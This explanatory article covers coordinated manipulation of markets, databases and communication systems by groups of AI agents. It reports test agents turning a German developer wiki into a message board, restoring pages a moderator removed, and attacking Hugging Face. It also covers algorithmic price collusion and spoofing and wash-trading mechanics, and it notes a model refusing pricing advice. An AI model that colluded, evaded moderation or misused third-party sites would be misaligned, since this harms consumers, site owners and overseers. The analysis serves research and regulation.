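# Coordinated manipulation of markets, databases and communication systems by groups of AI agents

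## What counts as coordinated manipulation by AI agents?

Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a timed test used a public German-language wiki for software developers to leave one another answers and progress reports. OpenAI acknowledged the episode in early September. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) counted 14,591 archived revisions under 3,103 user names.

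Coordinated manipulation by AI agents means matched actions by several agents that give other users a false picture of a shared environment or distort how it works. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders or editing records, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and that it acts for, which in the wiki case was OpenAI. A shared environment is a market, database or communication system that many parties use and can each change.

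Actions are matched when each agent's actions depend on what the others do, or when all the agents follow a common plan. The actions must also affect somebody outside the group. The wiki case meets this second half of the definition because a reference site for programmers became a message board for another company's software. Whether the agents gained anything from this is a separate question. Lütje compared 510 groups of agents reconstructed from the archive and found no robust link between coordinating and making progress on the test, though the archive does not record which answers were correct.

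The definition does not require intent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that it may be hard to say that a basic trading algorithm intends to collude, but such an algorithm can still damage a market.

Much coordination between agents is harmless, but a single conversation can include both harmless and harmful kinds. In the simulation behind *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), each agent runs a vending machine business at the same San Francisco location, sees its rivals' retail prices and can email them. The instructions for classifying those emails separate coordination on buying from coordination on selling. Pooling an order to reach a supplier's minimum may leave customers no worse off, but agreeing on a retail price takes money from them.

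### How a group comes to act together

In the simplest arrangement, one operator directs every agent. Hammond and colleagues list ordinary reasons for doing this: parts of a task may have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole task may be too complex for one agent, and a group can carry on when a member fails. An operator that wants to mislead a market can use the same arrangement and register its agents as if they belonged to unconnected people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

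Agents with different operators can also exchange messages, as the vending agents do by email. Some agents may build their own communication channel. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI agents under test set up a message board before they attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July 2026.

Agents can coordinate without messages if they can see the results of each other's actions. For example, one seller's software cuts a price, a rival's software matches the cut the next day, and after enough rounds each has learned how the other responds. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors arrive at high prices this way, without any agreement. Traders in the same asset are linked even if they never see each other's orders, because one agent's selling schedule changes the trading conditions its competitors face (*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, 2026).

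Coordination through the wiki falls between coordination through messages and coordination through visible actions. Agents left marks on pages, and agents that later found a mark acted on it, which is how some insects coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur in general, because agents may communicate very differently from humans.

Lastly, agents may act alike because they run on the same model. Suppose a hundred investment funds use agents built on one large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can make decisions in response to written instructions. A worrying headline appears, and all hundred agents sell within the same second. In this example of herding, each agent decided independently and would have sold even if the other ninety-nine funds had closed the day before. Nobody planned the sales or placed an order to mislead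 others.

The damage can still be much the same. The price drops further than the headline warranted, and anyone who has to sell that afternoon gets less. Hammond and colleagues think the conditions for this are likely to persist. Because few organisations can afford to build leading models, many agents will probably share a handful of them, along with their biases and security flaws. They suggest diversifying the models, which would help against herding but do little about a group that one operator directs.

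It can be difficult for an observer to tell which of these is happening. Two agents' decisions become correlated only if information reaches both, but that information can come from a common cause as easily as from a message. Lütje names shared-model similarity as one of several competing explanations for the common formats on the wiki and concludes that the data are insufficient to distinguish them. Hammond and colleagues take a borderline case from decision theory, in which an agent that knows its rival runs on the same model might reason that the rival will make the same choice it does, and so hold back from competing. This is more than herding because the agents coordinate through their similarity.

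### What numbers add

Most obviously, AI agents add volume. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is cheap, so the training cost is spread over what may be millions of running copies. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if ten thousand did this, the booking system would list restaurants as full while their tables were empty.

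A group can also make its agreement look independent. Readers give weight to reviews, votes and edits because they assume that each comes from a different person with their own reason for it. Lütje attributes the wiki's 3,103 user names to roughly a thousand agents. A visitor who counted names would have overestimated the number of participants about threefold, and would not have known that they were all part of a single company's test.

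Manipulation is harder to detect when it is split across accounts. One trader places large buy orders that it plans to cancel, which suggests demand that does not exist. Another trader, with no visible tie to the first, sells at the higher price that follows. An inspector who checks each account separately finds one trader who changed its mind and another who made an ordinary sale. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar concern that several agents might together get around the safeguards on AI models.

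Groups are also persistent. When a moderator began removing the agents' pages from the wiki in June, the agents made backups and pointed one another to them, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Outlook Business in *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Banning the agents themselves may not work any better. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that a developer can copy, slightly modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a banned agent can return under a new name with a clean record.

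### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and whether they have the same goals.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one of the report's own experiments, two models shared a simulated road, one trained on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other trained to pull left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The report's example is a set of simulations in which LLM agents draw on a common resource, such as a fishing lake. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54% of the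 time.

Hammond and colleagues count any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion, even when the agents' interests do not compete. Most coordinated manipulation is collusion in this sense, including cases where a single operator runs many agents. The sense that matters for markets is the narrower one economists use, in which competitors hold back from competing to share higher profits and keep each other in line by threatening punishment.

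Herding falls outside all of this. The report lists it under network effects, one of seven "risk factors" that make failures more likely. The foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the report, that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge, and the wiki episode began fifteen months later.

### How a market sets a price

Many exchanges keep an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell an asset, arranged by price. Suppose the book shows 100 shares for sale at $10.00 and another 100 at $10.05. Someone who wants 200 shares immediately must take both lots, and the next buyer faces a higher price still. Liquidity is how much a person can buy or sell without moving the price much. Market makers supply it by standing ready to buy and sell, which exposes them to customers who know more than they do about the asset's value.

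The economist Albert Kyle published a model of that exposure in 1985, and researchers now use it to test AI traders. In the version described in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), a few informed traders learn an asset's value v each period, but the market maker does not. Each informed trader i submits an order x_i, and people trading for unrelated reasons add a random amount u. The market maker sees only the total, y = Σx_i + u, and sets the price at p = λy, where the price impact λ is how much each unit of net buying raises the price. Trader i earns (v − p)x_i. A bigger order earns the margin v − p on more units but shrinks that margin by pushing the price towards v.

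In the competitive benchmark, or Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own action. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximises the participants' joint profit. For a market with two informed traders and random trading of standard size, Tran and Yu put the competitive order at 0.71 units for each unit of value and the cartel order at 0.53. The cartel members trade less and earn 9/8 of the competitive profit.

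People outside the cartel also lose information about what the asset is worth, because its price can only reflect what informed traders reveal by trading. If the market maker adapts its pricing to the traders' behaviour, Tran and Yu's formulas imply that the price accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the asset's value when two informed traders compete, and one-half when they act as a cartel.

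Studies of selling use the same benchmarks but apply them to prices instead of orders. They usually report an index that runs from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the cartel benchmark. If the competitive price is $10 and the cartel price is $14, a price of $13 scores 0.75.

### When a cartel holds

Each member of a cartel is tempted to cheat. While the others hold back, it can take a larger share for itself, at least until they notice. Whether the temptation wins depends on four quantities:

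- C is the profit a member earns per period while everyone cooperates.
- D is the higher profit it earns in the one period in which it breaks ranks.
- N is the profit it earns per period when everyone competes.
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a member puts on profit one period ahead, relative to the same profit now.

Suppose that the other members answer any breach by competing for ever after. A member that cooperates in every period can expect

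C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A member that breaks ranks collects D once and N from then on:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop from that one good period to the competitive periods that follow. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment (a lower N) reduces it.

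Tran and Yu credit this form of punishment to a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman. They work out the thresholds for the Kyle market with λ fixed at its competitive value. The values of D below follow from their profit formula.

| Profit per period (competitive profit = 1) | Two traders | Three traders |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, C | 1.125 | 1.333 |
| Breaking ranks, D | 1.266 | 1.778 |
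| Competing, N | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel | 0.529 | 0.571 |

Adding a third member raises both the profit from cooperating and the reward for cheating, but the reward for cheating rises more, so the larger cartel needs more patient members. Both thresholds are low compared with the discount factors of the learning agents in Tran and Yu's experiments, which range from 0.9 to 0.95.

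The calculation assumes that the others detect a breach immediately and with certainty. In the Kyle market, they may see only total orders. When one of two cartel members cheats, the total shifts by 0.27 standard deviations of the random trading for each unit of the asset's value, which is easy to mistake for noise. Tran and Yu instructed a pair of LLM traders to punish whenever total orders looked too large. Random trading kept triggering the punishment, so the pair's total ended up at 0.97 units per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70.

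Idowu and colleagues list other conditions that favour stable collusion, including a small number of participants who meet repeatedly, high barriers to newcomers, and weak monitoring by regulators or the press. Barriers to newcomers matter because the formula includes only the members' own responses, and an outsider who undercuts the cartel has no share of its profits to lose.

A group of agents can satisfy the inequality, meaning that a threat of permanent competition would be enough to deter members from breaking ranks, without having learned to make that threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports on 1,024 pairs of pricing agents trained by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. Their average score on the price index was 0.668, well above the competitive level. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one agent could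 still have earned more by breaking ranks.

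## What have automated traders already done to real markets?

Traders were using computer programs to distort markets well before anyone built trading agents on language models. Their methods include spoofing, wash trading and pump-and-dump schemes. Each changes something that other traders treat as information, such as the order book, trading volume or price, and each is easier with several accounts.

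### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone trades against them. Suppose a trader owns 500 shares that she could sell immediately for at most $10.00 each. She wants a higher price, so she adds three orders to the order book.

| Orders on the book | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| To sell at $10.04 | 0 | 500 (hers, genuine) |
| To sell at $10.02 | 300 | 300 |
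| To buy at $10.00 | 300 | 300 |
| To buy at $9.99 | 200 | 5,200 (5,000 hers, fake) |
| To buy at $9.98 | 200 | 5,200 (5,000 hers, fake) |

Other traders now see buyers for 10,700 shares and sellers of only 800. Expecting the price to rise, they buy the 300 shares at $10.02 and then her 500 at $10.04. She cancels the two fake orders, and the best price at which the new owners can sell is still $10.00. She has gained at least four cents a share, or $20, which is worth the trouble only if a program can repeat the scheme thousands of times.

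If somebody sells a large block while her fake orders are standing, she could end up with as many as 10,000 shares she never wanted. A spoofing program reduces that risk by keeping the orders a few steps away from the current price and moving them whenever the price moves. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, because they revise their prices as news arrives, so the offence depends on what the trader intended.

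With twenty accounts, the trader could replace her two large orders with twenty orders of 500 shares, one from each account. None of them would stand out, and the order book would seem to show twenty buyers instead of one. Each account could also do some ordinary trading, so cancelled orders would make up a smaller part of its record.

### Wash trading and pump-and-dump schemes

In wash trading, the same party is both the buyer and the seller. Suppose other people trade $5,000 of a new crypto token a day, and its promoter trades $1,000 of it back and forth between two of his own accounts 500 times. The token's reported daily volume rises to $505,000. At a fee of 0.1% per trade, this costs him $500. Investors who look for actively traded tokens may consider this one, and an exchange that ranks tokens by volume will move it up the list.

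Wash trading needs at least two accounts, because many exchanges block an account from trading with itself. With more accounts, a promoter can pass the token around a ring of accounts, which is harder to spot than two accounts trading back and forth. In 2024 the FBI created a token, NexFundAI, to catch companies that sold this service. According to US prosecutors, one of them, CLS Global, offered a program that traded with itself from several crypto wallets so that outsiders would not notice.

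In a pump-and-dump scheme, the organisers buy an asset cheaply, promote it until outsiders push up the price, and sell to those outsiders. Xu and Livshits (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, studied 412 of these events arranged through channels on the messaging service Telegram. In one that they followed closely, the price peaked 18 seconds after the organisers announced the coin's name. Channel members who read the announcement and typed in an order were mostly buying from people who already held the coin.

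Extra accounts help at every stage. The organisers can build up their holding without any one account standing out, praise the asset from many accounts that appear independent, and sell through accounts with no visible link to the praise.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program to sell them at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to a joint report published that September by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

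The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold little at any time. When their holdings grew, they sold, often to one another. This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. A program set to sell 9% of the volume would sell 900 contracts in a minute when real demand produces 10,000 trades, but 4,500 if fast traders resell the same contracts until the count reaches 50,000.

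In the four and a half minutes after 2:41 p.m., the E-mini fell more than 5%. During 14 seconds near the end of the fall, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts and increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to recover.

The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs automatically stopped trading because prices were moving too far, which left some shares with no realistic offers. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It recovered most of the afternoon's sudden drop within about twenty minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities,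 all at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

The regulators therefore attributed the crash to a large automated sale in a nervous market, amplified by other programs. CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the fund company had accounted for less than 9% of the volume while it was selling and had made more than half of its sales after prices began to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used the exchange's own transaction records to check how high-frequency traders had behaved. It found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, though in those conditions their usual trading made matters worse.

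#### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program that kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them as the market moved. Fake sell orders push the price down, the reverse of the example above. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his orders totaled between $170 million and $200 million, at times making up more than a fifth of all the sell orders on the book, and that he made a profit of about $879,000 that day. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

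Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. The CFTC argued that two hours of his fake sell orders had left the order book badly unbalanced, one of the conditions that led to the crash. However, by the CFTC's own account, he turned the program off at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used it on many other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that he could not have foreseen it.

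These positions are partly compatible. Sarao's orders were meant to discourage buyers, and they may well have reduced the number of buyers before 2:40 p.m. But that does not account for a fall of 5% in under five minutes after he had stopped. The mutual fund's selling rule and the fast traders' habit of passing contracts among themselves explain that fall much better.

Two kinds of harm occurred that day, and they call for different remedies. Sarao deliberately misled other traders about supply, and catching spoofers would have prevented that. The fund company and the high-frequency traders deceived nobody, but their programs would have amplified the fall even if every order on the book had been genuine.

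### Why shared models could strengthen herding

High-frequency traders had built their programs separately, but the programs reacted alike because the firms were in the same business. Similar strategies had already caused heavy losses in August 2007 at many "quant" funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, even though the overall market barely moved. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) ran a simple strategy of this type on actual share prices. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained nearly 6% on the fourth. They proposed that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and forced some of those to sell as well.

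Some financial products are designed in a way that makes many funds react to a price change in the same way. A leveraged exchange-traded fund offers investors a multiple of an index's daily return. To double the return on $100, it holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' money is down to $80. The fund must then sell $20 of shares to bring the holding back to twice the investors' money, or $160. Every other fund of its kind must also sell as the market falls. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that such funds can amplify falls in share prices.

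Shared AI models could make reactions even more alike, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that 100 funds each buy or sell one unit, with equal probability, and that ρ is the correlation between any two funds' orders. The standard deviation of their total order is then

√(100 + 9,900ρ).

If the funds decide independently, ρ is 0 and the total typically differs from zero by about 10 units. If one model makes the same decision for all of them, ρ is 1 and the difference is 100 units. A correlation of 0.3 gives 55. In Kyle's market, where the price moves in proportion to total orders, price swings grow by the same factor if λ, the price impact, stays the same.

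Dividing the 100 funds equally among five unrelated models still leaves a standard deviation of 45, more than four times the figure for independent funds. It therefore matters how many models the financial industry relies on. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms' conduct, published a survey of 196 firms. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. That figure covers every use of AI, including customer service and coding. Two funds that rent the same model can also give it different data and instructions, so a shared supplier does not imply a correlation close to 1.

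Some experimental evidence points the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had LLMs play a trading game that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Each player receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier players did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The LLMs relied on their own hints more than the professionals had and followed the crowd less. But they did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit in situations where following the crowd was the profitable choice.

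This result is reassuring about one kind of herding, in which traders disregard what they know and copy others. Because the game was built around private hints, it cannot measure the other kind, in which funds that share a model react the same way to public news without copying anyone. Project Logos comes closer to testing this, by having AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. It is run by the Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the project as still under way in late November.

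### How much AI agents trade today

Programs have carried out a large share of trading for decades, but most follow rules that people wrote. The mutual fund's program in 2010, for example, had one rule about volume. Far fewer firms let an AI agent decide what to trade and then place the order.

The October survey is the most detailed evidence for the UK, though only 105 firms answered the full questionnaire. Of those, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still made, according to Business Quarter. Agents could act within defined limits at 46% of the firms, had what the survey called conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%, or about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

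Trading is among the tasks that firms are least willing to hand over to agents. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of survey respondents expected agents to carry out high-impact tasks such as executing trades, approving outcomes for customers or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments. Professional traders seem to agree. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the survey answers came from their employers and are consistent with it.

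Crypto exchanges and prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, are much more open to automated traders. Many let anyone connect a program, and a person can often open any number of wallets. Some profitable trades are simple enough for a short script. If a bet on "yes" costs 48 cents and a bet on "no" costs 49 cents, a buyer of both pays 97 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders had made about $40 million from mismatched prices on the prediction market Polymarket in the year to April 2025.

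Estimates of fake activity on these venues count wash trading whether a person or a bot placed the orders, so they don't measure AI trading. The widely repeated figure that a quarter of Polymarket's volume is fake comes from *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which looked for groups of wallets that traded mainly among themselves. It put the share at almost 60% in one period in late 2024 and far lower a few months later. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated that wash trading made up more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated crypto exchanges. Neither paper shows how many of the traders were bots, let alone how many of the bots ran on an AI model that made its own decisions.

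The two pictures are consistent. Bots are common where anyone can trade and nobody checks identities, and most of what they are known to do there requires no AI. Regulated firms have more capable agents but mostly don't let them place orders.

### What the Bank of England has observed and what it fears

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, set out its concerns about AI in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It thought that firms using advanced AI to trade might take increasingly similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also thought that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, or that models might collude without their managers intending it or knowing. The Committee did not report that any of this had happened. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an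 external member of the Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. The Bank rejected this in a letter that MPs published in April. It said it was already running simulations, which would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

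Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, predicted in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech in Sintra, Portugal, that the financial system would quickly become more autonomous, including through agents that devise and execute trading strategies. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports her as saying that investors were so far using AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research. She worried that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if they drifted from the goals their users had set. She mentioned market-wide trading halts and kill switches as possible safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her as saying that the Bank was working with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank to learn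 "which aspects of agent design could drive herding behaviour".

Collusion came up again in November, when Hall, who was about to leave the Committee, warned in a speech that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall treated this as a new form of an old problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf pursues different aims. He stressed governance, transparency and making sure that agents comply with existing rules, and Legal 500 notes that he did not call for new regulations. A few days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed similar dangers, including herding, collusion and market manipulation, as CNA reported in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Neither warning, as reported, included a case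 in which AI agents had colluded in a real financial market.

The Committee's own assessment followed on 26 November. According to Business Quarter, the Committee thought AI agents still had limited use in systemically important financial functions, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank of England also cited unnamed recent incidents as evidence that agents become more likely to act against their users' intentions as they take on complex tasks with little supervision, whether alone or in groups.

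That autumn, the Committee had observed some hedge funds amplifying market moves in a familiar way. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting positions they had financed with borrowed money. Similar selling by hedge funds appeared to have contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs.

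## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Online sellers have let software set their prices for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Older pricing software follows rules that people wrote. Newer programs can develop a strategy by trial and error, so rival sellers' programs might learn to stop competing without being told to.

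In simulations this happens regularly. Evidence from real markets is much thinner, and the most informative study so far concerns German petrol stations.

### How a program learns from its profits

The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied use Q-learning. Each keeps its profit estimates in a table, with one entry for every combination of a situation and a price. After every period, the program corrects the entry for the price it has just charged:

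Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the situation the program saw before it chose, such as both sellers' latest prices.
- a is the price it chose.
- Q(s, a) is its old estimate of the total discounted profit from charging a in situation s and the best-looking prices after that.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate.
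- π is the profit it has just earned.
- δ is the discount factor, as in the cartel calculation earlier.
- s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any price a′ in that situation.

Suppose two sellers both charged $14 last period. One seller's program has an estimate of 99.5 for charging $14 again and 100 for cutting to $12, so it cuts. It earns a profit of 8. In the new situation, where it charged $12 and its rival $14, its highest entry is only 90, because in the past the rival has usually cut its own price next. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry for cutting becomes

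0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90) = 85 + 14.03 = 99.03.

This is less than 99.5, so the program will leave its price unchanged the next time both prices are $14. It has recorded only that price cuts tend to lead to less profitable situations, and has no concept of a rival or an agreement.

A program that always chose the price with the highest entry would learn little about other prices, so it sometimes picks a price at random. Calvano and colleagues made these random choices rarer over time. In the experiment they examined most closely, their formula implies that a program chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million.

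### Two programs in a simulated market

Two firms sell similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. A firm that charges more than the other loses some of its customers but not all of them. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. Each firm's program chooses from 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price to just above the cartel price. The only input to each choice is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs, and the table has an entry for each of the 15 prices after each pair, or 3,375 entries in all. The programs start with no information about demand and cannot send each other messages.

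Calvano and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times for each combination of settings. They considered learning complete when each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods. By then the programs' profits had settled between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the cartel benchmark, depending on the settings. In the main experiment the average was 85%.

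Calvano and colleagues tested whether anything deterred the programs from cutting prices, since high profits alone do not show this. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. When both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the firm's discounted profit, typically by 3% to 4%.

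This punishment is milder than the threat of permanent competition in the formula for cartels. A permanent punishment would not have survived the learning phase, when each program keeps trying random prices that look like cheating. After a small price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before their prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues see this as a sign of real punishment, because prices merely drifting back to a resting point would not first move further away from it.

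Collusion weakened when the researchers made punishment less effective. When the programs gave little weight to future profits (a discount factor of 0.35), profits fell to 16% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the cartel benchmark, and most of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, also ended up close to the competitive benchmark. Adding firms had a smaller effect. Three firms still reached 64% and four reached 56%, whereas in many laboratory experiments with human sellers, groups of four hardly ever collude.

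The evidence that pricing programs punish price cuts has held up less well than the evidence that they keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* confirmed that the programs respond to a forced cut, but found that, with learning switched off, the response deterred only a cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose. However, Tran and Yu forced cuts in copies of a running market and found that Q-learning programs do punish in this game.

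#### How long learning takes

In the Calvano study, programs with mid-range settings took an average of 850,000 periods to finish learning, or about eight years for a shop that changes its prices every five minutes. Profits start to rise well before learning is complete, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. However, much of what a program learns applies only to the rival it learned with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the cartel benchmark. Profits then recovered almost to their old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

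Other methods learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer kind of learning program that can choose any price instead of one from a short list. Some pairs of programs reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at one price change every five minutes. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could typically gain at most a few hundredths of a percent by cutting its price.

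Whether pricing programs keep prices high depends largely on when they stop experimenting with random prices. *Learning to Charge More (2025)* proves that, for any number of Q-learning firms, prices can lock in above the competitive level once experimentation ends, and it gives a minimum probability of this. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion (2025)* cites work in which Q-learning programs that kept experimenting often enough did not collude. It also found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations are therefore better evidence that collusion without an agreement is possible than that it is common.

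### Pricing agents built on language models

An LLM doesn't need a long training period in the market where it will set prices, so a seller can describe the job in a few sentences and start using it the same day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) reports that some large companies, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

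LLM agents set prices in the market from the Calvano study in runs of 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw its costs, both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which it could read in the next period. Its instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer program.

The researchers first tested five models as the only seller in the market. Claude 2.1 broke off two of its three runs by refusing to give pricing advice, on the grounds that it might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in every run, so the main experiment used it for both firms.

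#### How wording changed the price

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first added that it should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

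Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and cartel prices. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the cartel price, and the firms' combined profits came close to the cartel benchmark. The reminder about lower prices added no new information, since agents with either set of instructions always answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

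A third version of the instructions told agents that profit now is always better than profit later. The formula for cartels implies that impatient members are harder to hold to the agreed price, so this should have lowered prices. The average price was again 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than under the second version, on which the third was based. A firm that reworded its agent's instructions to make it more competitive could easily get no effect, or an unintended one.

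When the two firms gave their agents different versions of the instructions, the agent with the second version undercut the other and earned more. The agent with the first version charged less than when both agents had the first version. Sellers therefore have a reason to switch to the second, more aggressive version, and such switching might erode high prices over time. The experiment kept the instructions fixed, so it did not test whether this would happen.

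Fish and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in auctions where two agents bid for an item that both value equally. Agents kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

#### Did the agents hold back to avoid a price war?

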